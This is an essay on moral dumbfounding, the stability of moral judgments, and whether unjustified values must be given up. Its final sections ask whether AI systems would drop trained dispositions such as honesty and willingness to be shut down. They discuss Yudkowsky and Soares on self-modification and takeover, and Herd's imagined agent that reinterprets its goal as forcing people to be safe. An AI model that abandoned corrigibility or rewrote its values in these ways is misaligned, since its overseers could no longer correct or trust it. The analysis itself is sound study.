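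This result went against what many psychologists expected. A common theory, developed by Greene, holds that people follow moral rules because of automatic emotional reactions and weigh consequences by reasoning, which implies that looking for reasons should draw them away from rules. Haidt's theory implies that looking for reasons should have very little effect, because people find their reasons after they reach a verdict. The effect was modest, though, and on dilemmas like Trolley, where breaking the rule saves more people, the instruction to look for reasons made no significant difference by itself.

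Another possible explanation is that people who expected to explain themselves chose the answers that would be easiest to defend. "You mustn't kill people" is also easy to say to a researcher. Even so, looking for reasons did not weaken people's support for the rules. But these were mostly rules about protecting people or not harming them, and almost anyone can give reasons for those. It is much harder to find a reason to condemn Julie and Mark.

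When people hear reasons may also matter. Ng and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people answered a dilemma, then evaluated reasons for the option they had chosen, the one they had rejected, or both, and rarely changed their answers. Reasons seem to have more influence on people who haven't yet made up their minds, but the interviewer in Virginia gave his only after asking for a verdict.

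### What changes in a week without any argument

To tell whether an argument changed people's minds, researchers need to know how often people change them without one. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people, nearly all of them British, to judge six dilemmas in which killing one person would save five. About a week later, they judged the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise.

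On average, 14% of the answers had crossed the midpoint of the scale, switching between the view that the character should do it and the view that he or she shouldn't. Fifty-four per cent of people reversed at least one answer. The average reversal covered about three and a half points on a seven-point scale, which is more than a slight shift around the middle.

Better reasons explain few of these reversals. Only 19% came from people who said that thinking or talking about the stories had changed their minds. In a third round, another week later, those who had already reversed an answer were much more likely than others to reverse again, which suggests that their views were unsettled rather than changed. Some of them may not have taken an online survey very seriously. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found in *Moral preference reversals* that people's opinion of which of two acts is more moral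 can also reverse when researchers ask for it in a different way.

But writers design these dilemmas to be hard, whereas almost nobody finds Julie and Mark's case finely balanced. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected figures on how stable people's scores are on Haidt's moral foundations questionnaire, whose statements about purity come closest to most people's objection to incest. In two earlier studies, people's purity scores correlated with their later scores at 0.82 and 0.75. The correlations for harm, fairness, loyalty and authority ranged from 0.68 to 0.71 in one study and from 0.46 to 0.62 in the other.

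Purity was the steadiest of the five in both studies, perhaps partly because people differ so much about it. If a devout person and an atheist start far apart, they will keep their places in the ranking even if both shift a little. Still, nothing in these results suggests that judgments of this type are fragile, and a student who condemned the siblings would very probably do so again a week later.

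### People who reflect for a living

Moral philosophers have had years to reflect, and they hear the best arguments on every side. According to *Psychology of moral reasoning*, Haidt expects them to reason more than most people do, at least about issues in which they have no stake. Byrd's *Reflective reasoning & philosophy* reports that people with training in philosophy do better on tests of reflection.

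In a 2012 study, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether philosophers' moral judgments are more stable than other people's. They gave professional philosophers and other people pairs of dilemmas in different orders. The order shouldn't affect the verdicts, but people who had first read about pushing a man off a bridge were less willing to accept switching a runaway trolley onto one person. The order affected philosophers as much as everyone else.

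In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but this didn't help. Philosophers who said they were experts on the issue, or that they already had a stable opinion about it, were no more resistant than the rest.

The philosophers' verdicts shifted with the order of the cases, so this isn't evidence that unexplained judgments last, though the tendency for an irrelevant detail to shift them did survive years of reflection. An order effect is a shift in an average, so many philosophers may have given the same answer whichever case came first. Still, the result counts against the hope that long reflection leads people to base their judgments firmly on the reasons they would give for them.

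### Beliefs that find new support

Reflection can even help a belief survive when it shouldn't. Craig Anderson, Mark Lepper and Lee Ross, the psychologists who ran the 1980 firefighter experiment, concluded that their subjects kept a discredited belief partly because they had come up with explanations for it. Someone who reads that cautious people make better firefighters can quickly think of a reason, perhaps that they check a floor before stepping on it. That reason sounds just as sensible after the experimenter withdraws the case histories.

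Like Haidt's students, the firefighter subjects kept a belief after losing their original grounds for it. But they were not dumbfounded, because they kept it for a new reason. A student who goes home still bothered by Julie and Mark may also come back a week later with a better argument, but we would learn little from it about why she first condemned them.

According to Stephens and Tjøstheim, the philosopher Hilary Kornblith argues in *On Reflection* (2012) that reflection cannot provide what many philosophers have expected of it, such as a way to avoid beliefs that come from faulty inference. If he is right, surviving a long period of reflection is not a very good test of a judgment.

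### Absolute values that turn out not to be

Some people say that certain things, such as human lives or the survival of a species, must never be traded away for any benefit. The psychologist Jonathan Baron and his colleagues call these protected values. *Moral judgment as information processing* cites research showing that people who see an issue in moral terms tend to regard any trade-off as taboo. These values would seem to be the hardest to shift.

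In experiments published in 2000, Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of counterexamples to values they had called absolute. Many could think of situations in which they would give up some of the value, and they then stopped calling it absolute. People also accepted trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely and the benefit was large.

A man might say that nothing could justify letting a species die out. If his daughter asked whether he would sacrifice one species of beetle to stop an epidemic that was killing children, he might think about it and say yes. He would still care about beetles and object to a golf course that wiped them out, but he would have learned that "nothing" was too strong.

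So questioning can quickly correct a claim about how much a value weighs while leaving the value in place. Counterexamples work by setting a general claim against a verdict on a particular case, which can lead people to give up the claim. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong mention research in which people sometimes gave up the verdict when they noticed that it conflicted with a principle they accepted. A student who says only that Julie and Mark did wrong is harder to challenge with a counterexample, because she has made no general claim. If she says that incest is always wrong, someone can ask her about siblings who grew up in different countries and married without knowing that they were related. She may well make an exception for them and still condemn Julie and Mark.

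### An hour's discussion about eating meat

The best evidence that argument can change an everyday moral view comes from university ethics classes. In 2020, Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses. Half the students studied the ethics of eating meat, and the other half studied charitable giving for comparison. Each group read a philosophy article, could watch a related video, and discussed the topic in a 50-minute class.

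In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of the students who had studied meat agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29% of the comparison group. The researchers also obtained campus restaurant receipts for nearly 500 of the students. The share of purchases over about five dollars that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% among those who had studied meat and stayed at 52% in the comparison group.

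These are large effects for one article and one class. They are also more impressive than anything in the Julie and Mark experiments, because students can lie on a questionnaire but are unlikely to change what they eat just to please a teacher. Later research suggests that such changes can last. Andrew Jalil and colleagues gave students a talk about the effects of meat on health and the climate, and the resulting drop in their meat purchases had not reversed after three years.

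It is less clear that reasoning was responsible. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues say they don't know which part of the teaching made the difference. A video about farm animals may have made students feel sorry for the animals, which Haidt would describe as a new intuition rather than a conclusion. The class discussion let students see which way their classmates were leaning. The argument also gave students a reason to start condemning something they had accepted, based on a concern about suffering that they already had. An argument for accepting what Julie and Mark did has to remove a condemnation instead, without an equally strong feeling to draw on.

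### Judgments that faded over decades

The share of Americans who told the polling company Gallup that they approved of marriages between Black and white people rose from 4% in 1958 to 94% in 2021. Attitudes to homosexuality have also changed greatly. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, about seven in ten people said in 1973 that sex between two adults of the same sex was always wrong. The proportion was slightly higher in the late 1980s, but had fallen below four in ten by 2018.

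Many people once felt about homosexuality much as Haidt's students felt about incest. They found it disgusting, unnatural and obviously wrong. Haidt and Hersh found people dumbfounded about homosexuality too, but large numbers of Americans have since stopped judging it wrong. So if people can't explain a judgment but keep it when an interviewer objects, that doesn't show they will still hold it in 20 years.

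Some of this change happened without anyone being persuaded, as older people who disapproved died and younger people who had never disapproved took their place. But opinion on homosexuality moved too quickly for this to explain all of the change, so many people must have changed their minds.

It is harder to say what changed these judgments. Gay people argued their case, but they also came out to their parents and colleagues, who then had to reconcile the judgment with someone they knew. Television characters, court rulings and the wish to agree with friends all pushed in the same direction. These influences are consistent with Haidt's model, which, as *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* points out, leaves plenty of room for other people's influence.

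Some evidence suggests that the quality of the arguments mattered. Pontus Strimling and colleagues (2019) examined 44 years of American polling on moral issues. For each issue, they measured which side people could better support by appealing to harm or fairness. Opinion among both conservatives and liberals tended to move towards that side, and moved faster where the advantage was greater. Opinion on gay rights, where opponents found it hard to point to a victim, was among the fastest to change.

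This pattern fits the view that people slowly give up judgments they can't defend. It also fits a simpler explanation, that they notice nothing bad has happened. A mother who sees that her son and his husband are happy, and that her neighbours' marriages have not suffered, may change her mind without hearing any argument. Experience will usually support the positions that have the best arguments about harm, so polling data can't easily separate the two explanations.

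### When keeping a judgment costs something

Most of the evidence on dumbfounding concerns judgments about fictional strangers, such as Julie and Mark. A student who condemns them gives up no money, pleasure or friendship, so she has no reason to look for a way out of her judgment. She can also keep it all her life without having to act on it.

*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research that used the same method as Ng and colleagues, reports that people give moral rules more weight when they judge whether an action is acceptable than when they decide what to do themselves, even when that decision is hypothetical.

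Reflection may also have a different effect when the person judging has something to lose. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* describes a game in which players with time to deliberate punished others more for failing to cooperate. They also did more hypocritical punishing, in which a player punishes someone for a failure he is guilty of himself. They cooperated less too, but this result is hard to interpret because the delay applied mainly to decisions about punishment. Deliberation seems to have made these players more willing to enforce the rule on others without making them more willing to follow it. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, argues that reflection also leads people towards the greater good when they would have to make the sacrifice themselves, though he notes that most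 of the clear evidence concerns sacrificing someone else.

In the Soul task of the Virginia experiment, students who refused to sign the contract gave up two dollars, even though some could give no reason for refusing. The sum is small, but it makes their refusal better evidence of commitment than any verdict on the siblings, which cost them nothing.

Suppose two sisters both feel that nobody should build over a grave, and neither can say why. One lives in a city flat and will never face the question. The other owns a field with an unmarked grave in it, and a developer offers her £200,000 for the land. If she turns him down, and is still content with that ten years later when the roof needs replacing, her value has survived a test no interviewer could have given.

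If she sells, it is harder to know why. She may have thought properly about the grave for the first time and realised that her feeling had no basis. Or she may have wanted the money and found it convenient to decide that the dead don't mind. A high price gives people a reason to examine a value more carefully, but also a motive to reject it. To find out whether reflection alone had changed her mind, someone would have to ask her sister, who had nothing to gain.

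### Which judgments last

Some moral judgments persisted through the same decades in which condemnation of homosexuality declined. In the General Social Survey, around seven in ten Americans or more said in the early 1970s that extramarital sex was always wrong, and about as many still said so in the late 2010s. Strong feelings and religious teaching initially supported both judgments. But an affair usually has a victim, the husband or wife at home, and people who tried open marriages in the 1970s repeatedly ran into jealousy and deceit. Even people who have never put that reason into words will see it confirmed in their friends' divorces. Homosexuality had no such victim, and disapproval of it faded as more people saw this for themselves.

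Unexplained judgments are therefore most likely to last where a tacit reason supports them or where nobody seriously challenges them. Both conditions probably apply to the condemnation of incest. Real cases often involve abuse or a wrecked family, so experience tends to support the taboo in general, even if those harms are absent from the story of Julie and Mark. Couples like them also have strong reasons to keep their relationship secret, so few people knowingly meet a harmless one. Condemnation of incest survived the counterarguments in the Virginia, Limerick and Brno studies, but it has not been tested by people getting to know such couples, as condemnation of gay couples was.

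Verdicts on finely balanced dilemmas are much less durable, since about one in seven reverses within a week without any argument. People often stop claiming that a value is absolute after a single good counterexample, but they usually keep the value. There is no comparable figure for people who admit to having no reason, the group most relevant here, because none of these researchers identified them and asked them about Julie and Mark again a year later.

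## Must a rational person give up a value that cannot be justified?

If somebody went back to those people after a year and found that most of them still condemned Julie and Mark without being able to say why, we would know that the judgment lasts, but not whether they were right to keep it.

Haidt's team expected a rationalist to say that the students were wrong to keep their judgments, because nobody should hold a judgment without reasons. This argument assumes that a rational person holds a judgment only if she has a reason for it, and that a student who can't come up with a reason doesn't have one. If both assumptions are true, a rational student would give up her judgment.

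The premise about the student is doubtful, since most people who distinguish Denise from Frank can't state a difference between them either. But we can still ask whether a student who had no reason at all, stated or tacit, would have to change her mind.

### Where reasons run out

Hume wrote in *Concerning Moral Sentiment* that if you ask a man why he exercises, he will say he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants that, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't tell you. Hume concluded that the questions can't go on forever, so people must want some things for their own sake, which are called final values.

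If every moral judgment needs a reason, and every reason is a further judgment, then a rational person would have to give reasons endlessly or argue in a circle. Nobody can meet that standard, including people who think rationality requires it.

A student who runs out of reasons may have stopped before reaching a basic value, one that gives reasons but does not rest on any. The philosopher Jesse Prinz thinks dumbfounding shows people arriving at such values. In *Why Is Moral Dumbfounding Significant?*, Butterfill objects that it shows only that some moral judgments don't come from reasoning with known principles.

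"Incest is wrong" doesn't look much like the end of Hume's chain of reasons. Nobody who has been in pain wonders why people avoid it, but people can ask whether the rule against incest covers half-siblings, or step-siblings who grew up together. First cousins may marry in some American states but not in others. People who argue about where to draw the line bring up genetics, upbringing or family roles, so they treat the rule as following from something else. The Virginia students did the same when they appealed to harm.

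Kronqvist and Elgabsi (2023), in *Dumbfounded by the Facts?*, think that Haidt overlooked the central fact of his story. He once asked whether it was acceptable for two consenting adults "who happen to be siblings" to make love, as if their being siblings were a detail. Kronqvist and Elgabsi argue that, for many people, this is what makes the act wrong. On this view, a subject who told the interviewer that incest was wrong anyway had already given his reason. They call such people confounded rather than dumbfounded, because they are unsure whether to think of the night in the cabin as incest or as sex between consenting adults.

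An idea of a family role can't justify a rule by itself, because people can build bad rules into it. A man who sincerely asked what was wrong with sleeping with his sister might seem not to understand what a sister is, and that reply has some force. But for centuries a husband could have said that a wife who disobeyed him didn't understand what a wife is.

A better place to stop justifying would be the value that the taboo protects, perhaps that people should be able to grow up and live among relatives who don't regard them as possible sexual partners. That value would explain why many people also object to a stepfather sleeping with his adult stepdaughter. A student who can only repeat that incest is wrong has stopped before reaching that value. She may still be rational, but she will struggle to say which cases her rule covers.

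### Having no reason and having a reason for doubt

Lena and Omar are each clearing out a dead friend's flat. Each finds a diary and feels sure that reading it would be wrong, but neither can say why. The friends had no surviving family and never asked anyone to keep the diaries private.

Omar then learns that a hypnotist at a party the week before had planted the suggestion that the word "diary" would disgust him. Lacewing, in *Expert moral intuition and its development*, cites an experiment that makes this more plausible. Thalia Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at a neutral word, and those people judged characters more harshly when the story contained it. Guglielmo's review suggests that inducing disgust generally has little or no effect on moral judgments, but the example only requires that disgust could affect Omar's judgment.

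Omar now has a defeater, a positive reason to doubt his judgment. He has discovered that he would have felt the same about a diary that his friend had published, so his feeling doesn't indicate whether he should read this one. Lena has no argument for her judgment, but she had none yesterday either, and she has learned nothing since that makes it less likely to be correct.

The hypnotist's trick removes Omar's evidence that reading the diary is wrong, but it doesn't prove that reading it is all right. If he trusts Lena's judgment in general, her unease about her own friend's diary still gives him some reason to leave his shut. But if he found a note inside the cover asking whoever found the diary to read it, he would have a reason to think that reading it was fine, even if nobody had ever hypnotised him.

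Some philosophers think the origins of a judgment are irrelevant to assessing it. The blog post *Psychologists Mangle Philosophy* (2008) argues that philosophers should assess arguments on their merits, whatever led people to make them. A commenter replied that the cause of a belief can be evidence about whether it is true, even if it doesn't logically settle the question. The blogger accepted that outsiders might use such evidence, but added that it matters less the better we understand the arguments. That makes origins especially important when people are dumbfounded, because they have offered no argument to assess.

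A failed search for reasons can also be a ground for doubting a value, depending on how likely the search was to find any reasons that exist. A man who can't find his passport has better reason to conclude that it isn't there after emptying a small drawer than after glancing around a warehouse. A few minutes with Haidt's interviewer is more like the glance around the warehouse, particularly as people are so bad at reporting what guides their judgments.

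There may also be a defeater that applies to all moral judgments. Butterfill's *Lecture 06* lists a claim by the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong that discoveries in psychology can show that any judgment about a particular moral scenario needs justification. If irrelevant details such as the order of the questions often change people's verdicts, a person would again need reasons, because she couldn't trust a verdict of her own without some reason to think it reliable. But the order effects and the reversals within a week came mostly from finely balanced dilemmas, and judgments about incest seem to be much more stable. Those judgments could still be mistaken, but the instability of other verdicts gives little reason to think so.

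### Fitting judgments and principles together

The political philosopher John Rawls gave some judgments weight before anyone had justified them. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he started from considered judgments, roughly those people make calmly, confidently and without a personal stake. A person compares these with general principles and changes whichever seems less credible until they fit together, a result Rawls called reflective equilibrium. Singer (2005) explains in *Ethics and Intuitions* that Rawls modelled the method on science, where researchers usually accept the theory that best fits the data but may dismiss an odd measurement if the theory is otherwise convincing.

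Suppose Maya believes that Julie and Mark did wrong, that incest is always wrong, and that cousins shouldn't marry. She also believes that consenting adults do nothing wrong if they harm nobody. These beliefs are inconsistent, and at first she thinks she should give up the ones about incest. Then she considers a therapist who sleeps with a willing patient and, by luck, does no harm. She is sure that the therapist acted wrongly, so she has a reason to doubt her principle about harm that doesn't depend on her beliefs about incest.

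She tries another principle, that people shouldn't sleep together if their relationship depends on not treating each other as possible sexual partners. This covers the therapist and also Julie and Mark, so she keeps her judgment about them. It doesn't cover siblings who grew up apart, so she limits her rule about incest to people who have been family to each other. It also doesn't support her view of cousins, since she hardly knows her own. She remembers picking up that view from playground jokes about a neighbouring village, and discards it.

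Maya found a justification for condemning Julie and Mark that she didn't have at first. Her reasoning wasn't circular, because the therapist case gave her a separate reason to reject the principle about harm. If she had seen nothing wrong with what the therapist did, she would have had a better reason to give up her judgment of the siblings.

The method also helps explain what was wrong with the views of the one man in Study 3 whom Royzman and colleagues counted as dumbfounded. He believed that the act was harmless, that harmless norm-breaking isn't wrong, and that the act was wrong. These beliefs can't all be true, which is a worse problem than lacking a reason. But he could have resolved the contradiction without giving up his verdict on Julie and Mark. The woman who dropped her principle rather than her verdict did something Rawls allows. Her change would be reasonable if her new view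 also led to sensible judgments in other cases, but special pleading if she adopted it only to condemn Julie and Mark.

Coherence is a weak test, however, because a racist can adjust his principles and verdicts until they match perfectly. Singer objects that Rawls's method is inherently conservative because it measures a theory against judgments people already hold. The philosopher Norman Daniels defends a wider version, in which people also consider any grounds for distrusting those judgments, including where they came from. Singer doesn't object to this version, but he thinks it is close to vacuous because it could permit someone to reject all her ordinary moral beliefs. Even so, it would not allow anyone to keep the three beliefs of the man in Study 3.

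### Whether a feeling of wrongness is evidence

Singer thinks people should trust their moral intuitions far less than they do. He argues that a moral theory has to establish what people ought to do, rather than explain data as a scientific theory does, so it could conflict with every common intuition and still be the best theory available.

Singer's main example is the difference between throwing a switch to divert a trolley onto one person and pushing a large stranger in front of it. Joshua Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged such cases, and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close-up and personal. People who approved of pushing the stranger took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. *Fresh Air?* notes that later research has led to a slight revision of the conclusion. Singer thinks people evolved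 a strong reaction to shoving someone to his death, but none to throwing a switch, because our ancestors could only kill at close quarters. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing someone was available a million years ago.

He adds that philosophers have spent decades looking for a principle that justifies the difference, and that others have found a counterexample to each attempt. One proposal was that pushing the stranger uses him as a means. But most people also approve of sending the trolley round a loop where a man's body will stop it, which uses him as a means too. The philosophers' search has been far more thorough than any in Virginia, so its failure is stronger evidence that no justification exists. The search has not failed completely, though. In the experiment by Hauser and colleagues, fewer people approved of the loop when stopping the trolley depended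 on the man's body.

Singer mentions Julie and Mark only as evidence that intuitions produce judgments, but his argument extends easily to their case. Applied to them, it becomes the strong argument used in the Harvard experiment, that disgust which evolved to prevent inbreeding is no reason to condemn a couple who used contraception.

But unlike Omar's hypnotist, evolution gave people the aversion to incest in response to a harm that is real and morally important. The aversion is like a smoke alarm that also goes off when someone burns the toast. Seeing the toast is a good reason to ignore the alarm this time, but not to remove it. The philosopher James Woodward and the neuroscientist John Allman, cited in *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions*, likewise treat emotional intuitions as benign shortcuts.

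A more serious difficulty is that Singer needs intuitions too. He thinks it rational to push the stranger because one death is a lesser tragedy than five, and a critic can ask what supports that belief. Singer replies that it doesn't seem to be a product of evolution, because a general concern for strangers gave no evolutionary advantage. He suggests that it may be a rational intuition, like the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's axiom that, from the point of view of the universe, nobody's good matters more than anyone else's.

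This reply is not very convincing. Even if natural selection didn't produce a belief, something else unreliable might have. Evolved sympathy may also have contributed to the belief that it is bad when people die. Singer accepts that brain scans can't prove a moral view without a moral argument. His moral argument here is that killing someone at close quarters is no worse than killing him from a distance, and he relies on readers to find that obvious. He has given good reasons to trust some intuitions more than others, but his argument still depends on intuitions.

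The bioethicist Leon Kass (1998) trusts the reactions that Singer wants to discount. In *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, written after the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep, he argues for a ban on human cloning. He admits that revulsion is not an argument, but holds that in crucial cases it expresses a deep wisdom that reason can't fully put into words. He thinks nobody can give an argument that does justice to the horror of father-daughter incest, cannibalism or even murder, and that this doesn't make the horror suspect. In his view, if people everywhere recoil from a practice, their revulsion is initial evidence against it, and anyone who calls the reaction superstition has to prove it.

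Murder seems to be Kass's strongest example, but anyone can explain that it is wrong because the victim wanted to go on living. That explanation may sound feeble beside the horror, but it is a good reason. People's confidence that murder is wrong therefore can't show that they should trust their revulsion when they have no explanation for it.

Southworth and Swoyer, in a textbook section also called *The Wisdom of Repugnance*, point out that people not long ago made similar arguments from disgust against interracial marriage and against women wearing trousers in public. Kass admits that people now accept some things that once repelled them, but says this isn't always for the better. He thinks that films, cartoons and jokes have made people more accepting of cloning. His view is very hard to test, because he can call revulsion wisdom if it persists and say that people have forgotten how to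 shudder if it fades. He gives no way of recognising the crucial cases in advance.

Kass's best defence is that revulsion is only initial evidence, which people can overturn. White people who felt disgust at interracial marriage had grown up in a society that taught them to look down on Black people, which is an excellent reason to disregard the feeling. The couples could also say exactly how the bans had harmed them. But this defence would leave Kass claiming only that revulsion counts for something until there is a reason to doubt it. Disgust at other people's sex lives and marriages has such a bad record that it shouldn't count for much.

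### Being right without being able to say why

Jacobson's defense of dumbfounded people doesn't depend on trusting disgust. He thinks there are good reasons to condemn what Julie and Mark did, including the danger to their relationship, and that people may be justified in condemning it even if they can't give an interviewer those reasons. Lacewing cites Jacobson in describing the idea that virtue is a skill involving a sensitivity to moral situations, rather like perception. An experienced carpenter can rightly say that a shelf won't hold, because she can see that it won't, even if she can't explain the physics. Lacewing also suggests that intuitions can be more or less reasonable, which makes the contrast between intuition and reason less sharp than Haidt's experiments imply.

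A good reason doesn't justify a person's judgment if the judgment doesn't depend on it. If a man refuses to cross a bridge because it is green, and the bridge turns out to be rotten, he avoided the danger by luck. If the danger to the siblings' relationship justifies the students' verdicts, those verdicts should depend on it. In the experiment by Stanley and colleagues, reminding people of possible harms changed their verdicts only slightly, though many of them may already have had the danger in mind.

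Jacobson could answer that a person's belief can be connected to the reason for it through other people. Parents who have seen what incest does to families might teach their children that it is wrong, and the children would be justified in believing them. As with the chemists and the bleach, the children would be justified only if somebody along the line knew the reason.

The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a different objection to the demand for reasons, that looking for one can itself be a failing. In a case he discussed, a man can save only one of two drowning people, and one of them is his wife. He saves her, but only after reflecting that she is his wife and that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations. Williams remarked that this man has had "one thought too many", because his wife might have hoped that the thought that she was his wife would be enough. Williams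 believed that without such attachments people would have little reason to care about anything, including impartial morality, so he thought it absurd to require people to check that acting on them is morally permissible before doing so.

One could reply that the husband needn't think about permission while he is in the water, but should be able to justify himself afterwards. Williams would probably say that the marriage doesn't need the justification then either. A harder case for him is a man who rescues a white stranger before a Black one because "he's one of us" and feels no need to think further, though he should. Williams's example persuades people because they already accept that a husband may put his wife first. It is good evidence that some values need no further support, but it doesn't help anyone decide which ones.

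A husband's love is also very different from a student's opinion of two strangers. The "comfortably dumbfounded" students in Virginia may have felt as little need for a reason as the husband does, but they were condemning other people. Williams was more demanding about reasons when other people's freedom was at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes the British committee on obscenity and censorship that he chaired, which in 1979 opposed restricting material unless there were reasonable grounds to think it harmful.

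It seems right that people need to justify a value when they want to impose it on others by law, but not when they only live by it themselves. A woman who won't read a dead friend's diary doesn't owe anyone an explanation. If she wants the law to stop other people from reading diaries, they can fairly ask her for a reason they can assess, and "it's just wrong" isn't one. Kass wanted a law against human cloning, so revulsion was not enough. He seems to have recognised this, since he went on to argue that cloning would confuse a child's identity and turn having children into a kind of manufacturing.

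### Which version of the norm survives

A rational person doesn't have to justify every value she holds, because nobody could. But more limited demands are reasonable. If a judgment seems like it should follow from something more basic, as "incest is wrong" does, she should try to find out what that is, though she can keep the judgment while she looks. She also owes other people reasons if she wants to restrict what they do.

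A rational person does have to answer defeaters, which are positive grounds for doubting a value. Once Omar knows about the hypnotist, he would be irrational to keep trusting his disgust. This requirement also covers most of what is right in the demand for coherence. When two of a person's beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, so she has a positive ground for doubt, even though the contradiction doesn't show which belief to give up. Coherence isn't sufficient, because a consistent racist still has reason to doubt his values.

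A rational person may keep a value she can't justify if she can answer every serious reason to doubt it. A student who condemns Julie and Mark's incest has at least two such reasons to answer. Her disgust may have evolved in response to the danger of inbreeding, which contraception largely removes, and people who condemned homosexuality and interracial marriage with the same certainty were mistaken. She can reply that incest often wrecks families, whereas those relationships had no comparable victims. This reply supports the taboo in general, but it gives much weaker support to her verdict on a couple who came to no harm. She can reasonably go on thinking that they did wrong, but she should be less sure of it than "I just know" implies.

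## The claim that an AI would abandon dispositions it cannot explain

A person can rationally keep a value she can't justify if she can answer the serious reasons to doubt it. An AI system might follow a stricter rule and drop every value it had no reason for. That would matter for safety, because developers rely on training to make systems honest and willing to be switched off, and training may instil this behaviour without giving the system any reason for it. Written out, the worry has four premises:

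1. Training leaves an AI system with dispositions that it has no reason for.
2. A capable system will examine its dispositions.
3. An agent that examines a disposition and finds no reason for it gives it up.
4. The system can change itself.

The conclusion is that trained safe behaviour will not last.

The human evidence bears mainly on the third premise, that agents give up what they can't justify. Many of the students Haidt studied went on condemning incest after they had run out of reasons. But they couldn't rewrite their own minds, whereas an AI might be able to. Their responses also provide almost no evidence about what training does to a neural network, or whether the network will examine the result.

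The premise also has to mean that an agent in Lena's position, with no argument for a value but no reason to doubt it either, would give the value up. It isn't enough that an agent gives up a value when it finds a defeater, as Omar did with the diary.

Taken strictly, the third premise can't describe any working agent. Every chain of reasons ends somewhere, as Hume pointed out, so a system that abandoned everything it had no further reason for would abandon its final values, and then whatever it did for the sake of them. It would also have to abandon the rule of abandoning what it can't justify, unless it had an endless chain of reasons for that rule.

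The first premise is doubtful for language models. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes most of the arguments anyone has made for honesty. Some developers also supply reasons on purpose. The AI company Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models that explains the reasons for many of its instructions, and the forum post *Constitutional AI Alignment* argues that these explanations should make the models' behaviour more stable under reflection. The explanations may well help, but a model might recite a reason without its behaviour depending on it, as people do when they defend an answer they never gave. If the behaviour does depend on the reason, a good enough counterargument could lead the model to abandon both the reason and the behaviour.

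### What Yudkowsky and Soares say about reflection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to the four-premise argument in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would take over the world and make it worthless by human standards. In the supplement, they respond to the hope that a clever enough system would notice and repair the flaws in its values.

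One reply is that a system would use its current preferences to decide which preferences to have, as people do. Evolution shaped people to spread their genes, but those who understand this would still rather love a few children than spend all their time at sperm or egg donor clinics. They judge their love of their children by what they care about now, not by what evolution selected for.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a disposition that might disappear is curiosity. Suppose training gives a system an impulse to explore unfamiliar things, which is useful because exploring often turns up valuable information. A more intelligent system could estimate the likely value of the information and explore only when it is worth the trouble. If the system isn't fond of its curiosity, Yudkowsky and Soares think it is liable to conclude, correctly, that it has outgrown the impulse, and may then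 remove it. They expect the beginnings of kindness to be at risk too, though they work through only the case of curiosity.

The system removes its curiosity because it doesn't value curiosity for its own sake and has found something that serves the same purpose better. It can explain the impulse, and it can replace curiosity only because it has worked out what curiosity is for.

Their other example is a system that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. It has no further reason for wanting this, and people would find the goal absurd. But when the system reflects, it sees that wanting giant cheesecakes leads to giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. Yudkowsky and Soares call such a goal "self-endorsing" and contrast it with a habit of making overconfident predictions about biology experiments. The system would want to correct that habit, since almost any goal is easier to reach with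 accurate predictions. They compare the cheesecake goal to people's love of their families and of sunsets, which nobody expects people to give up through reasoning.

So on their view, a system would not remove a disposition just because it lacked a reason for it. They are pessimistic because they expect the values that survive reflection to be strange. Safety therefore depends on whether a system's honesty is more like the curiosity or the cheesecakes.

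Honesty that began as a means could also become a final value, if AI systems grew attached to their habits as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people don't separate means and ends very well. Someone who has driven to the same supermarket a hundred times may miss the drive after moving to another city, although she only ever went for the groceries. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to be messy too, but not in the same ways as people.

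### An agent that asks why it follows instructions

Hardly anyone seems to defend the stronger claim that lacking a reason for a disposition is enough to make an AI abandon it. Seth Herd, a former psychology and neuroscience researcher, probably comes nearest in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). He imagines SuperClaude, a future language-model agent that behaves ethically and can work through long tasks. After sorting product reviews into real and fake ones, it asks itself why it did that, and remembers that it was trying to find out whether the product is any good because the user had asked. Then it asks why it does what users ask and, like Haidt's students when asked why incest is wrong, gets stuck: "I guess I just do that? Why?"

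Herd argues that an agent has a reason to work out what its highest goal is, because it can fail by misunderstanding that goal. Herd admits that questioning the goal seems pointless, since an agent sent to fetch coffee won't fetch it if it decides to do something else. But a neural network's goals are implicit in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody has written them down precisely, so the agent could be wrong about what they are. Developers also train agents to check whether each step of a task serves the larger purpose, and Herd sees no sharp line that would stop this checking before it reached the highest goal.

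Herd thinks SuperClaude might decide that following instructions simply is its goal, or that its goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest in the way its makers intended. But it might also decide that being harmless means forcing people to be safe, or that it can choose goals perfectly well without people. He thinks there are so many plausible interpretations that some kind of misalignment is likely by default, though he stresses how uncertain he is. In the bad outcomes, SuperClaude changes its behaviour because it has reached a new view of what it was trying to do all along, not because it could find no reason to follow instructions.

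### Reflective and unreflective alignment

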